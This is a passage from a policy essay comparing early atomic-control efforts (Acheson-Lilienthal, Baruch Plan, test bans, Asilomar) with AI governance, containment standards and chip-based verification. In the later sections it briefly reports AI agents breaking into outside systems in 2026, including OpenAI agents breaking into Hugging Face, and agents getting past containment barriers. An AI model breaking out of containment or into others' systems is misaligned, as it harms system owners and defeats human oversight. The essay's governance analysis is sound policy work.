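Rivalry with another power weakened both efforts. In 1946 the Canadian spy case persuaded Congress that the United States would stay ahead by keeping secrets, so Congress tightened control over scientists. Trump believes the country will stay ahead of China by building faster, so he resists controls on companies. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September. His argument is stronger against a long pause than against testing. The United States would not lose its lead because of an audit that takes weeks, and security rules could make American models harder for China to steal.

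Szilard and Oppenheimer agreed that the bomb was dangerous but disagreed about who should run atomic energy. Hinton and LeCun disagree about how dangerous AI is, so a governor or president can reject a strong bill and still cite an eminent scientist in support. California's compromise law requires companies to reveal more because Li's group and Hinton's allies both wanted that.

The atomic scientists also had the advantage that Congress had to pass some law, because wartime powers could not last. Blocking a bad bill therefore created an opening for a better one. If Congress passes nothing on AI, companies can carry on as before, so opponents of a law can win by delaying. The state laws have changed this a little, because they give companies a reason to want a single national law. But all three of December's main federal bills leave stronger state laws in place, which gives up much of what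 the bills' supporters could offer companies in return for their support.

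## Seeking international control

A national law cannot stop another country from building the same weapon or AI system. Atomic scientists were already thinking about this problem in 1944. Bohr wanted to approach Stalin, and Bush and Conant suggested that an international body could inspect atomic work in every country. In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and Byrnes asked Acheson to prepare an American policy for it.

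Byrnes had changed his mind since May, when Szilard failed to persuade him and he told Szilard that the bomb might make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write that Byrnes turned to cooperation after finding that the bomb did not help him in talks with Moscow.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

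Acheson's committee appointed five consultants, who worked on little else from 23 January to 16 March 1946. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, chaired the group. Oppenheimer was its only nuclear physicist, and the other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* credits Oppenheimer with leading the group to its main proposal, and Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, calls him the primary author.

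The consultants first tried to design a system in which countries would run their own atomic plants and inspectors would make sure that nobody built bombs, but they unanimously gave up on it. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explained that producing atomic power involves much the same steps as producing a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge the operators' intentions. A single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, perhaps even students. Few talented people would want such a job, and inspectors who did no research of their own might not recognise a new kind of plant.

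Barnard and his fellow consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would also run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use small research reactors and, later, power reactors with leased fuel. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would break the treaty, whatever they said the ore was for, and the consultants called such a mine a "red light".

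Bayes' rule shows why this makes a better alarm. The strength of the warning is

*P*(mine if a country is preparing a bomb) / *P*(mine if it is not)

If countries may mine uranium for power, peaceful ones will mine it too, and the ratio is close to one. The ratio becomes very large if only the authority may mine uranium, because a peaceful country then has almost no reason to mine it.

The authority could not defend its plants against the country they stood in. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, other countries would still have similar ones. Baruch later estimated that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so a seizure would have given other governments at most about a year's warning of a bomb.

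The consultants were right that every bomb would need uranium or something made from it, since even a hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion. But their plan also depended on uranium being scarce. Summerscales notes that by the 1950s geologists had found far more of it than people expected, which made owning all the mines impractical.

They also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in other isotopes that would make it unusable in bombs. They admitted that a determined country could reverse this, and guessed that turning one power reactor's fuel into a few weapons would take two or three years. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible. That is largely true of plutonium but overstated for uranium, because uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 is useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again.

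### What Baruch changed

On 17 March, the day Acheson sent the report to Byrnes, Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American case. Congress trusted Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, but he knew little about atomic energy. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan, and Truman soon regretted appointing him.

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), a speech to the UN commission on 14 June, kept the international authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Baruch insisted that none of the five permanent members of the Security Council could use its veto over the council's decisions to escape punishment. He argued that a country could build a bomb while the council was still debating.

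Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought the veto was a distraction. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the other countries would be free to respond, by war if necessary, and no vote in the council could prevent that. Baruch's demand therefore added little to American security but gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse.

Wallace also objected to the order of the steps. He argued that the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its uranium and scientific progress. Baruch wanted a survey of raw materials near the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The United States could therefore learn what the Soviet Union had and then back out. The same criticism applies to Oppenheimer's group, which wanted to start with raw materials and did not say when the United States would stop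 making bombs.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Soviet proposal, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | An international authority owns uranium and dangerous plants | An authority owns or manages dangerous plants, with control of mines to be settled later | A treaty bans making, keeping and using atomic bombs |
| Penalties | None specified | Swift international punishment | Each country punishes violators under its own law |
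| Veto | Left open | No veto to protect violators | Veto stays |
| American bombs | Given up at a later stage, with no date | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

### The Soviet answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented his government's proposal five days after Baruch's speech. He wanted countries to ban the bomb first and discuss controls afterwards. The United States would have had to destroy its weapons before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

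Soviet diplomats later softened their language. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's files. On 7 November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for not mentioning international control. He suggested calling for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed two days later. Molotov was mainly answering the criticism, and the Soviet Union could still have vetoed anything the council did. In October a Soviet diplomat had privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control.

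The commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, so they went no further.

### Why the talks failed

Oppenheimer thought the lack of Soviet cooperation was an essential part of why international control had failed, but not the whole explanation. In a 1948 article that Summerscales quotes, he wrote that Americans must ask why they had failed "in a matter so overwhelmingly important to our interest". He thought the United States should have approached the Soviet leaders directly instead of relying on the UN, and that it had preached openness while guarding its secrets.

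Baruch made a difficult offer worse, but he probably did not cause the failure. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

American officials were not very eager for a deal either. They were bringing troops home from Europe and wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion. Many also expected to keep their monopoly for years. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

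Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. The hardest to remove was a conflict over how much inspectors could see. Let *T*(needed) be the least access that would convince the United States that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme. Let *T*(safe) be the most access the Soviet Union could allow before inspectors had, in effect, drawn a target map for American bombers. A deal is possible only if

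*T*(needed) ≤ *T*(safe)

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so *T*(safe) was very low. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme would have satisfied both the United States and the Soviet Union. They think an agreement would have required a very different history, such as one in which Stalin died in 1945 or the two sides were equally strong.

This account is convincing, though Zaidi and Dafoe warn that it relies more on American records than on Soviet ones. It also makes Oppenheimer's remedy look too optimistic, since a private meeting with Stalin would not have changed what inspectors might reveal. But the explanation is specific to 1946, and the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements later, when both had large arsenals and could watch each other from a distance.

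In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

### Pugwash and the 1963 test ban

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell published a manifesto asking governments to renounce war because of the hydrogen bomb. Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. Rotblat signed too, as did Joliot-Curie, who had refused to hold back his results in 1939. Two years later 22 scientists, including Szilard and three from the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They came as individuals, but many later participants had influence with their governments. The meetings let scientists from both sides try out ideas that diplomats could not yet propose.

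Their best documented influence on a government proposal concerned nuclear tests. Underground explosions can look like small earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites about seven times a year, but the Soviet Union would allow only two or three inspections. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic seismographs, or "black boxes", in each country to reduce the need for inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept such stations in a letter to President Kennedy that December.

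The treaty did not include the black boxes. The two countries failed to agree on the number of inspection visits and decided to leave out underground tests. The treaty of 5 August 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from outside. Oppenheimer's disarmament panel had relied on the same idea in 1952, when it proposed a hydrogen bomb test ban that would need no inspectors.

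Scientists helped in other ways. They measured the fallout, and in 1958 Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Experts from both sides met in Geneva the same year to work out how to detect explosions. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists used their foreign contacts to influence their own leaders, and Khrushchev's letter supports this in the case of the black boxes. But the Cuban missile crisis and the two countries' interests probably mattered more to the treaty itself. The crisis had frightened both leaders in October 1962, and both countries had just finished large series of tests. Both could also keep testing underground, and each conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

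### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Scientists had less to do with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. China had tested a bomb in 1964, and the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep the weapon from other countries, especially West Germany. Under the treaty, the five countries that had already tested bombs could keep them but had to negotiate towards disarmament. The others promised not to acquire any, and in return they could get help with nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, would inspect their plants.

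The IAEA is much weaker than the authority Oppenheimer proposed, because it inspects plants that countries own. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty also avoided the problem of 1946, since neither superpower had to open its weapons plants to inspectors.

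Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, as did American promises to defend allies and the cost of building a bomb. But Iraq showed that the consultants of 1946 had been right to doubt that inspection alone would be enough. Iraq belonged to the treaty and let the IAEA into its declared sites while running a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

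Countries without the bomb also complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. In a 2019 lecture in honour of Szilard, the physicist Zia Mian described how those powers had repeatedly promised steps towards disarmament without taking them. In 2017, 122 countries agreed on a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear powers has joined it. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

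### AI summits and scientific panels

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also backed an international scientific review, which Bengio agreed to chair. The review became the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025 and second in February 2026.

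Bengio's panel has a narrower task than Oppenheimer's group had. It summarises the evidence but does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to take part. It also means that nobody has given the summits a detailed plan to accept or reject, like the one Oppenheimer's group gave Acheson. The summits have also come to focus less on safety. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration in Paris in February 2025, and the next host, India, called its meeting an "AI Impact Summit".

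The UN General Assembly created a second panel in August 2025, with 40 experts who are to report every year on AI's risks and opportunities. It too may not prescribe policy, and it does not cover military uses. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over American objections. The UN panel has a broader mandate from the world's governments than Bengio's, but it lacks the support of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

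### The letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. Containment means keeping a system under development from reaching outside networks or acting without permission. Reuters reports that the scientists wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also wanted developers to report every containment failure to a register that would eventually become public. They asked companies to adopt strict standards immediately, while governments worked on a formal system.

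David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the Canadian technology news site BetaKit that he and others had drafted the letter after talking to people in AI and security. Their proposal is much more limited than Oppenheimer's in 1946, since the new body would own nothing and the companies would keep their models. That makes it more realistic. Governments could start a register without settling who will lead in AI or how likely extinction is, and engineers could use it to learn from one another's mistakes.

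A register depends on companies to report their own failures. If an agent breaks into someone else's system, the victim may notice, much as foreign instruments can detect a nuclear test, but only the developer may know if an agent gets past one barrier and stops at the next. A company that reports honestly would also look worse than one that hides its failures, so the body would need inspectors or penalties before its figures were reliable.

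### How governments have responded

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board" before the letter appeared. It would regulate the testing and release of models and collect reports of incidents, so it would have more power than the body the scientists asked for. The EU's technology chief said the AI Act was enough.

On 11 October, two days before the letter, the Trump administration lifted its block on American companies giving early access to their models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. Early access gives a second government some independent knowledge of the strongest American systems, but only while Washington allows it. When Congress cut Britain off from atomic information in 1946, Britain responded by building its own bomb. Building its own frontier AI companies would be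 much harder.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the most ambitious proposal so far, a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a good forum because the United States and China both belong to it. But it works by consensus and has no inspectors, so national governments would have to enforce any agreement.

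China signed the declarations at Bletchley and Paris, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Its officials prefer rules made through the UN to rules made by a group of Western countries. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay suggests that the party takes the danger seriously, but it does not show that China would let foreigners inspect its data centres. Molotov's inspection proposal of 1946 is a reason to wait for details before assuming that it would.

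### What inspectors could check

| | Atomic bombs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium ore | Advanced chips, which one Taiwanese company mostly makes |
| Large sites | Enrichment plants and reactors | Data centres with tens of thousands of chips |
| Finished product | Metal that a country must produce afresh for each bomb | A file that anyone who has it can copy |
| Signs from outside | Tests shake the ground and release radioactive material | Buildings and power lines are visible, but not what the chips are doing |

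Training a frontier model still takes a large site. A common AI chip of 2022, Nvidia's H100, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. To complete 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in 100 days (8.6 million seconds), a company would need

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

Newer chips are faster, so it would need fewer of them, but the building and its electricity supply would still be hard to hide.

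Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would choose chips at random and check that the snapshots matched the training a company had declared. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check *m* chips, then

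*P*(they catch it) = 1 − (1 − 0.029)^*m*

With 100 chips, the chance is about 95 percent. Checking that many is far less work than stationing 300 inspectors at one diffusion plant, but it would catch only a run on registered chips whose records nobody had faked. To deal with hidden chips, a government could borrow the consultants' idea from 1946 and make any large unregistered cluster illegal, whatever its use, so that finding one would be a "red light".

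This would be a much greater burden than controlling uranium was. Uranium had few other uses in 1946, while the chips that train models also run services for more than a billion people. Any fixed limit on computing would also weaken as training became more efficient, as California's threshold does.

Copied software is the hardest part to control. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive, and one or two servers can run it. Once the weights are public or stolen, inspectors can't recover every copy. They could still watch for the large numbers of chips needed to run thousands of copies at once, but not for a single agent on a rented machine.

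An AI agreement would also face the conflict over access that blocked a deal in 1946. An inspector who could see enough of a data centre to verify a training run might be able to steal the model. Shavit's scheme is meant to reduce this risk by keeping the weights on the owner's premises and giving inspectors only short codes that identify each snapshot of the weights. Engineers would have to show that the scheme works on the chips companies use today and that neither government could tamper with it.

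A chip agreement would also require China to trust a system built on a supply chain that the United States and its allies largely control. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which countries that regulate frontier AI would share its benefits and restrict other countries' access to chips. China could reasonably see that as another Baruch Plan, in which the leading power keeps its lead while its rival submits to controls. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

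Hatz's review also covers a suggestion by Hendrycks and colleagues that countries could deter one another from trying to dominate through superintelligence by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. This would need no treaty, but each government would have to judge from outside whether a rival was close to superintelligence. If it judged wrongly, it might attack an ordinary data centre.

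## Judging whether a warning worked

Oppenheimer's group got most of the technical questions right in 1946, and international control failed anyway. Einstein's letter of 1939 suggested that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft, yet Roosevelt set up a committee within days of hearing it. A warning can be right without having any effect, and it can have an effect despite its mistakes. The four questions that Grace's findings suggested can therefore serve as steps in a method:

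1. Split the warning into separate claims. Check each one against what people knew at the time (*ex ante*) and against what happened later (*ex post*).
2. Find out who had the power to grant the request, whether it reached them and what they did.
3. Work out how else the same decision might have come about, and how soon.
4. Look for effects that the warner did not intend.

The double check in the first step comes from Ord. It guards against blaming Szilard for a reasonable fear of a German bomb and against giving too much credit for a lucky guess.

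| Warning | Which claims were right | Response | Difference it made | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication ban, 1939 | Right that fission releases spare neutrons and could lead to bombs | The French team published | Little at first, but it prepared physicists for the journal controls of 1940 | Habits of secrecy that outlasted the war |
| Letter to Roosevelt, 1939 | Right about the chain reaction, too doubtful about carrying a bomb by air | Roosevelt created a small committee | Perhaps weeks or months in the date of the bomb, in either direction | May have contributed to the bombing of Japan |
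| Bohr's appeals, 1944 | Right about the arms race | Roosevelt was friendly, then joined Churchill in refusing | None | Official suspicion of Bohr |
| Petition to Truman, 1945 | Right that rival powers would get the bomb | Truman never saw it | None on the bombing | Officials kept lists of the signers |
| Campaign for civilian control, 1946 | Right that the army's bill threatened research, too hopeful about civilian control | Congress created a civilian commission | Large | None clear, though the final law had harsher secrecy penalties |
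| Advice against the hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Right about American prospects, too hopeful about Soviet delays | Truman overruled it | Little | Helped to cost Oppenheimer his clearance |
| AI statements, 2023 | Right that AI would soon become much more capable; extinction risk unresolved | No leading laboratory paused; governments held a summit | Some, but hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT | Possible publicity for AI companies |
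| AI requests, 2025 to 2026 | Right that people could lose control of AI agents, at least briefly; extinction risk unresolved | Companies promised to admit evaluators; no ban or binding speed limit | Too early to say | A slowdown could protect the leading companies |

The 1946 campaign has the strongest claim to have changed policy, because without it Congress would probably have passed the army's bill.

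Oppenheimer's 1949 advice against developing the hydrogen bomb was easier to reject because scientists disagreed about it. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* calls the debate the first major schism among them. Truman could overrule Oppenheimer knowing that Teller and Lawrence wanted the weapon.

The two AI rows are provisional, and the last is especially hard to judge because of the 2026 break-ins. OpenAI might well have slowed its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, even if Hinton had never signed anything.

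### Working through the 1939 letter

Hargittai gives the usual account, in which the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. But in the interview with Grace, Wellerstein doubted that the letter had much effect on whether or when the United States built the bomb.

Wellerstein argues that without Einstein's letter, other people would have brought fission to the government's attention. Sachs already knew about fission and used the letter as the final excuse to raise it with Roosevelt. The Naval Research Laboratory was also looking into it. In 1940 Vannevar Bush set up the National Defense Research Committee, which took over the uranium committee, and Wellerstein thinks a group like the uranium committee would have appeared by then at the latest. The uranium committee was also funding only experiments. By about 1941 the Americans had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but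 that a bomb was too difficult to justify the effort. The British report, which had nothing to do with Einstein, changed their minds.

This is a good argument that the letter did not decide whether the United States built a bomb, but a weaker one that it did not affect when. Wellerstein called the conclusion speculative and pointed out that the committee had involved several scientists who might otherwise have been busy with other war work. The committee also spent some of its money on the graphite experiments that led to the Chicago reactor, and reactors made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb.

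Suppose that without the letter, the reactor work had run three months late. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235, which did not come from a reactor, so it could still have been ready in August 1945. But Ord reports that just after the war, the United States expected to make only about six bombs of that type a year. A second one might have taken two months, and Japan might have surrendered before it was ready. Even a delay this short could therefore have spared Nagasaki.

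The letter might also have delayed the bomb. It led to the committee under Briggs, who locked the British report in his safe. Without that committee, the British might have sent their report to someone who would have acted on it.

A rough calculation can combine these possibilities. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the letter made no difference to the date, a 20 percent chance that it brought the bomb forward by three months, and a 10 percent chance that it delayed the bomb by two. On average, the letter then brought the bomb forward by

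0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 months

The average delay is about twelve days. The percentages are invented, and historians could reasonably choose others. The average is also misleading, because the bomb would not have arrived twelve days later in any of the three cases, and the 20 percent case matters most.

### Three verdicts on the atomic scientists

Hatz sums up Grace's verdict on Szilard as limited or ambiguous success at best. According to MIRI, Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts had probably slowed the German project "in expectation", or on average across the ways events might have gone. That may have made little difference. Wellerstein thought the secrecy campaign was Szilard's most important contribution because it started the system of checking papers that the government later took over.

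Ord judged the atomic scientists as a group and found "some notable successes", but no obvious good effect overall. The successes include Szilard's withholding of the graphite and plutonium results. Ord weighs them against the scientists' technical work, which spies passed to Moscow and which helped bring on the Cold War quickly. Park and colleagues later showed that the German graphite really was unsuitable, so withholding the graphite results achieved less than it seemed when Ord wrote in 2022.

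Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis were more interested in why the scientists failed. *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (Palladium, 2021), by Lerangis, sets out the argument. Szilard arrived in Berlin in the 1920s without credentials and won over the leading physicists with his ideas. He expected Washington to work the same way, but officials there cared about who was entitled to speak. When a British scientist urged James Conant in early 1941 to speed up work on fission, Conant decided the complaint was "out of channels" and ended the conversation.

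Lerangis contrasts Szilard with Bush, who in 1940 wanted a new agency for weapons research. Bush first won support in the army, the navy, Congress and the White House, and then got Roosevelt's approval in less than ten minutes. He later admitted this was an "end run" around the established channels, but once in charge, he insisted that everyone else use them. He had some reason to, since inventors were flooding his office with proposals they all called vital to the war.

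The three verdicts differ partly because they are based on different measures of success. Grace and Ord ask whether the scientists made the world safer, while Burja and Lerangis ask whether the scientists got what they wanted. Szilard, for example, could have got everything he wanted in 1939 and still made the world more dangerous.

Writers also disagree about the evidence. Ord names Bush among those who held back the American programme, while Wellerstein calls him probably the most important person in getting the Manhattan Project started. Each is right about different years, since Bush resisted until 1941 and then pushed hard. Ord writes that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt to accept his plan before Churchill blocked it, whereas Burja and Lerangis count the episode as a failure. Burja and Lerangis have the better case, because the evidence that Roosevelt agreed comes mainly from what he told Bohr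 and Frankfurter, and he was agreeable to many people whose advice he did not take.

Mark Oliphant is the hardest case for Burja and Lerangis, because he had no position in the American government yet helped change its policy. According to Ord, Szilard joked after the war that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one. Lerangis replies, in effect, that Bush went to the president only after the British report reached him officially. That may be how Bush saw it, but Oliphant had already persuaded Lawrence, who took the case to Bush's deputy.

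Burja and Lerangis's strongest claim, that scientists must become the decision-makers to have reliable influence, goes too far. Even Palladium concedes that Szilard's campaign for civilian control partly worked, and he held no office. The reader of Langosco's review who defended Szilard and Bohr also mentioned two other successes, the 1987 Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer and the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The scientists involved were probably no more influential than Bohr. The reader thought they succeeded because governments' interests were closer to what they recommended.

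### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria with new genes might cause new diseases. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes from tumour viruses. Berg had already postponed an experiment of that kind.

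The halt appears to have held until the following February, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California. A few lawyers and journalists also attended, according to Greenfieldboyce (2025) in *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits on genetic*. The scientists agreed to resume their experiments, with precautions matched to the likely danger of each. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded, and it later relaxed the rules as evidence of safety built up.

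Berg's group had several advantages over Szilard in 1939. They were asking for a delay in experiments they wanted to do themselves, whereas most signers of the 2023 AI pause letter were asking other people to stop. A few months' delay would do little harm, and no country was at war. The National Institutes of Health could also deny funding to anyone who broke its rules. But these rules did not cover secret military work. The Soviet Union was already starting a programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons, a subject the meeting's organisers had left off the agenda.

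Critics object to treating Asilomar as a model. Capron, who took part, told Michigan Public (2025) that worry about the dangers had prompted the meeting, but that most participants were more excited about continuing the research. Parthasarathy argues in *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, published by the Ford School of Public Policy, that the meeting reinforced the idea that only experts should guide the rules and that physical danger should be the main concern. The scientists did not foresee later disputes over who could own engineered organisms, or how differently people in poorer countries would see the technology. *Taking responsibility* (2025), an article in *Science*, calls the meeting's reputation "near-mythic".

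Other critics think the meeting was too cautious. In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos describes three competing accounts of the meeting: that it was a model of responsible self-government, that it needlessly disrupted science, and that it was an elitist exercise that shut people out.

No known epidemic has come from the experiments that worried Berg. This could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was always small. Later evidence suggests the danger was small for most of the experiments, since researchers continued safely after the rules were relaxed. But Berg's group could not have known that in 1974, so the halt was reasonable even if much of it proved unnecessary.

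### Why remembered warners look wise

Asilomar and Szilard are also poor evidence of how often scientists' warnings are right, because people remember them for being early or influential. Biographers seldom write about scientists who warned of dangers that never appeared.

The effect can be large. Let *p* be the share of all warnings that prove right, *a* the chance that people remember a right one, and *b* the chance that they remember a wrong one. Then

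share of remembered warnings that were right = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose only 10 percent of warnings are right, and people remember 80 percent of the right ones but only 5 percent of the wrong ones. Then 64 percent of the remembered warnings are right, so a historian who studied only famous cases would overestimate how often warnings are right.

JonahS (2013) ran into this problem in *Can we know what to do about AI?* when looking for people who had acted on forecasts of ten years or more. Carl Shulman, a reader, commented that the ratio of successes to failures in the list was "almost meaningless" because many of the cases were famous for being prescient or influential. JonahS thought that was too strong. Shulman was right about the ratio, but he also said that comparing the failures with the successes could still be useful.

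AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for cases like Szilard's. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 cases and scored them from 0 to 10, giving nearly half the weight to how many years ahead people had acted. Cases also scored higher if people had acted on complex predictions, with little support from other scientists and little chance to learn from mistakes. Szilard scored highest, at 7.24, followed by Alexander Fleming, at 7.11, for his 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin could breed resistant bacteria.

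The scores were rough, and they did not measure whether a warning was correct. *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that forecast mass famine in the 1970s, scored 5.99, slightly higher than Asilomar. A wrong warning can look much like a right one before the outcome is known. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard was "half-crank and half-visionary", and that there had been no good reason in 1934 to think his idea would work.

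Hinton was famous before anyone could know whether AI would escape human control, so his fame does not depend on hindsight in the same way. But he became famous for being right about neural networks when many colleagues were wrong. That record is a good reason to listen to him on what AI can do, but a weaker reason to trust his view on whether it will kill people.

### Counting false alarms

Government regulation leaves better records of mistaken warnings than biographies do. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged cases in which governments had acted against a health or environmental danger that turned out not to exist. They confirmed only four:

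- a feared epidemic of swine flu in the United States in 1976
- saccharin, an artificial sweetener
- the use of radiation to preserve food
- southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease

Most of the other cases turned out to be real risks or unsettled scientific questions. Some were alarms that never led to regulation, and others were choices between two risks. The four confirmed mistakes mainly cost money, but the swine flu response also caused some deaths.

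The share of all warnings that are false may differ from 4 in 88, because the 88 cases came from claims that regulators had overreacted and are not a random sample. Hansen and Tickner also counted only alarms that governments acted on, and officials presumably ignore many of the weakest ones. Some of the unsettled cases may yet prove false. Hansen and Tickner clearly favour precaution, and concluded that fear of false alarms "is misplaced". Their claim that missed dangers are much more common is hard to test, because the agency chose its examples as case studies and did not count missed dangers systematically.

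The review weakens a common argument against precaution, since most of the supposed examples of overreaction did not hold up. But it cannot show what is lost when precaution stops a useful technology from being developed. Critics have this loss in mind when they call the precautionary principle a "blunt instrument", as Cambridge Network reports.

A warning that works can look like a false alarm. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency found no convincing false alarms for its first volume, and lists the millennium bug as a possible case to examine later. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and programmers feared that these machines would fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers spent years repairing software, and little went wrong. Countries that spent far less also had few serious failures, which suggests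 that some of the work was unnecessary, although those countries benefited from software that others had already fixed.

A successful slowdown of AI would raise the same difficulty. If companies spent two years on safety and no disaster followed, critics could say the danger had never existed. The best evidence against that claim would be records of the faults engineers found and fixed in that time, just as lists of repaired programs are the best evidence that the millennium bug was a real danger.

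### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Many lessons for AI come from a single case, the atomic bomb. Hatz's review of 43 works shows that critics see large differences between the two. States took control of nuclear weapons early, but private companies lead in AI. Unlike a bomb, AI has uses throughout the economy. No event has produced agreement about the danger of AI as Hiroshima did for the bomb. The break-ins of 2026 alarmed many people but were far less destructive than the bombing of a city.

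Hinton's task is harder because AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, but the bombing also complicates the verdict on Szilard. The reader of Langosco's review wondered whether people would have become so averse to nuclear weapons if they had not seen what one did to Hiroshima. If not, a successful petition in 1945 might have made a later nuclear war more likely. Teller had given a similar argument for refusing to sign. Nobody can test this argument, and it would be a poor reason to kill tens of thousands of people, but it shows that even a good warning can have uncertain long-run effects.

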